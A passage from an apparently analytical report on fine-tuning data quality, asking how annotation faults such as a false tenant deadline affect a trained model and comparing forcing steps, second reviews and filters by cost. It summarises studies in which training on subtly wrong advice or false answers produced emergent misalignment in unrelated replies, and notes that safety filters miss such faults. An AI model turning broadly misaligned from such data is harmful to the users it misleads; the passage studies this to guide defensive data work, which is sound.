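A 10% fault rate may still matter, because a hundred general questions can't show whether a model has learned one particular false deadline. Ten landlord replies that all give the same false deadline of 60 days might change what the model tells tenants while leaving every other answer as good as before.

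Standard tests may also miss early signs of broader harm. In experiments on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI monitored an internal feature of GPT-4o that is linked to toxic characters. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were subtly wrong health advice or insecure code, although the model still passed every behavioural test. Nobody knows whether such a change matters if the share of errors stays that low.

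### Which faults do the most damage

The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Shape of Thought* describes a 2024 experiment by Havrilla and Iyer in which models trained on worked solutions tolerated many isolated slips, such as one miscalculation, but suffered from even a few logical errors that spoiled every later step. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of wrong answers with those of typing and grammar errors on three older models. When 40% of the answers were wrong, one small model's accuracy at judging the tone of reviews fell from 94% to 58%, while typing errors left it at 94%. But the typing errors were in the questions, and the wrong answers were in the text the model had to learn. The experiment therefore suggests that annotators should spend less of their time tidying users' messages, but it doesn't show that slips in a reply are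 harmless.

The model's existing beliefs also seem to matter. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of them harmful in themselves. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The researchers think the misalignment comes from teaching a model to assert things it still represents as false. When they embedded a false fact in a coherent story, the model believed the fact more and usually became less misaligned.

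Every answer in those training sets was wrong, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary annotation, but the explanation is still useful. If a drafting model writes "60 days" because it learned the wrong deadline, and the next model learned the same one, training on the draft will probably reinforce a factual error without causing broader misalignment. Errors that annotators introduce could carry a higher risk of misalignment, because the model may have already learned the correct answer.

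Even a correct edit can harm the trained model. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), training replies that contain facts the base model doesn't know can teach it to produce plausible answers when it is unsure. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that after models learned new facts, their accuracy on questions they had previously answered correctly fell by about 15 percentage points, although changes to the training method reduced the drop to about 2. An annotator who replaces "60 days" with "30 days" has corrected the draft but may have added a fact that the model doesn't know. A reply that asks where the flat is and tells the tenant how to find the local deadline might be a better training example. Scoring annotators only on whether the final number is right would discourage that edit.

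A forcing step may also remove too few faults to change the model. In the 10,000-draft example, it cut the number of missed faults by a fifth. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed a random fifth of the examples from a set made up entirely of bad career advice. The resulting model was misaligned about as often as before, in roughly 45% of its answers. Removing the fifth that an analysis had identified as most influential reduced this to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. Repeated factual errors may fall more directly when faulty examples are removed, but this experiment suggests that 20% fewer faults does not necessarily mean 20% less harm.

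Before paying for a trial of forcing steps, a project could therefore run a cheaper test by training one copy of a model on unreviewed drafts and another on the same drafts after experts had corrected them as fully as possible. Both models would answer the same new questions about deadlines, disputes and missing information, and experts would score the answers. Training each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. If expert correction makes no measurable difference, a forcing step that achieves only part of that correction won't either. If it makes a large difference, the project could go on to compare drafts from the groups in the trial.

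### Other ways to spend the money

The forcing step in the high-fault example cost $1,667, which would also pay for a second ordinary review of 3,250 drafts, about a third of the set. Suppose a filter can pick out a third of the drafts that contains 60% of the faults, and the second reviewer catches 30% of the faults that the first one missed. That rate is lower than the usual 50% because people tend to miss the same faults.

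| Use of $1,667 | Reduction in faulty drafts |
|---|---|
| Forcing step on every draft | 247 |
| Second review of a random third | 96 |
| Second review of the risky third | 245 |
| Replacing the risky third with new drafts after ordinary review | 461 |

A second review is about as good as forcing if the project can target the risky drafts, but much worse otherwise. Targeting also improves forcing, since applying the step only to the risky third of drafts would remove about 169 faulty ones for $542, or roughly $3 each instead of $7. Using both would probably work better than choosing one, especially if the second reviewer starts from the user's message and the sources instead of the draft.

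Filtering appears to be the best option in the table, but whether it is depends on what the filter detects. If it detects actual faults, the project can discard the faulty drafts and replace them. If it only detects risky subjects, such as law, replacing the flagged drafts with new ones on the same subjects doesn't reduce the number of faults, because the new drafts will be faulty just as often. Replacing them with drafts on safer subjects reduces faults, but only by teaching the model less about law.

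Existing safety filters are unlikely to find the faults that matter here. Paulo and colleagues report that WildGuard, which detects harmful text, separated bad advice from good almost perfectly. But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran another safety filter on their false-fact data, it flagged at most 2.2% of the examples. A polite reply with the wrong deadline contains no harmful language for such a filter to detect. A program that compares each claim with a source would be more likely to find the error, and a project could test that program on the same planted errors it gives its annotators.
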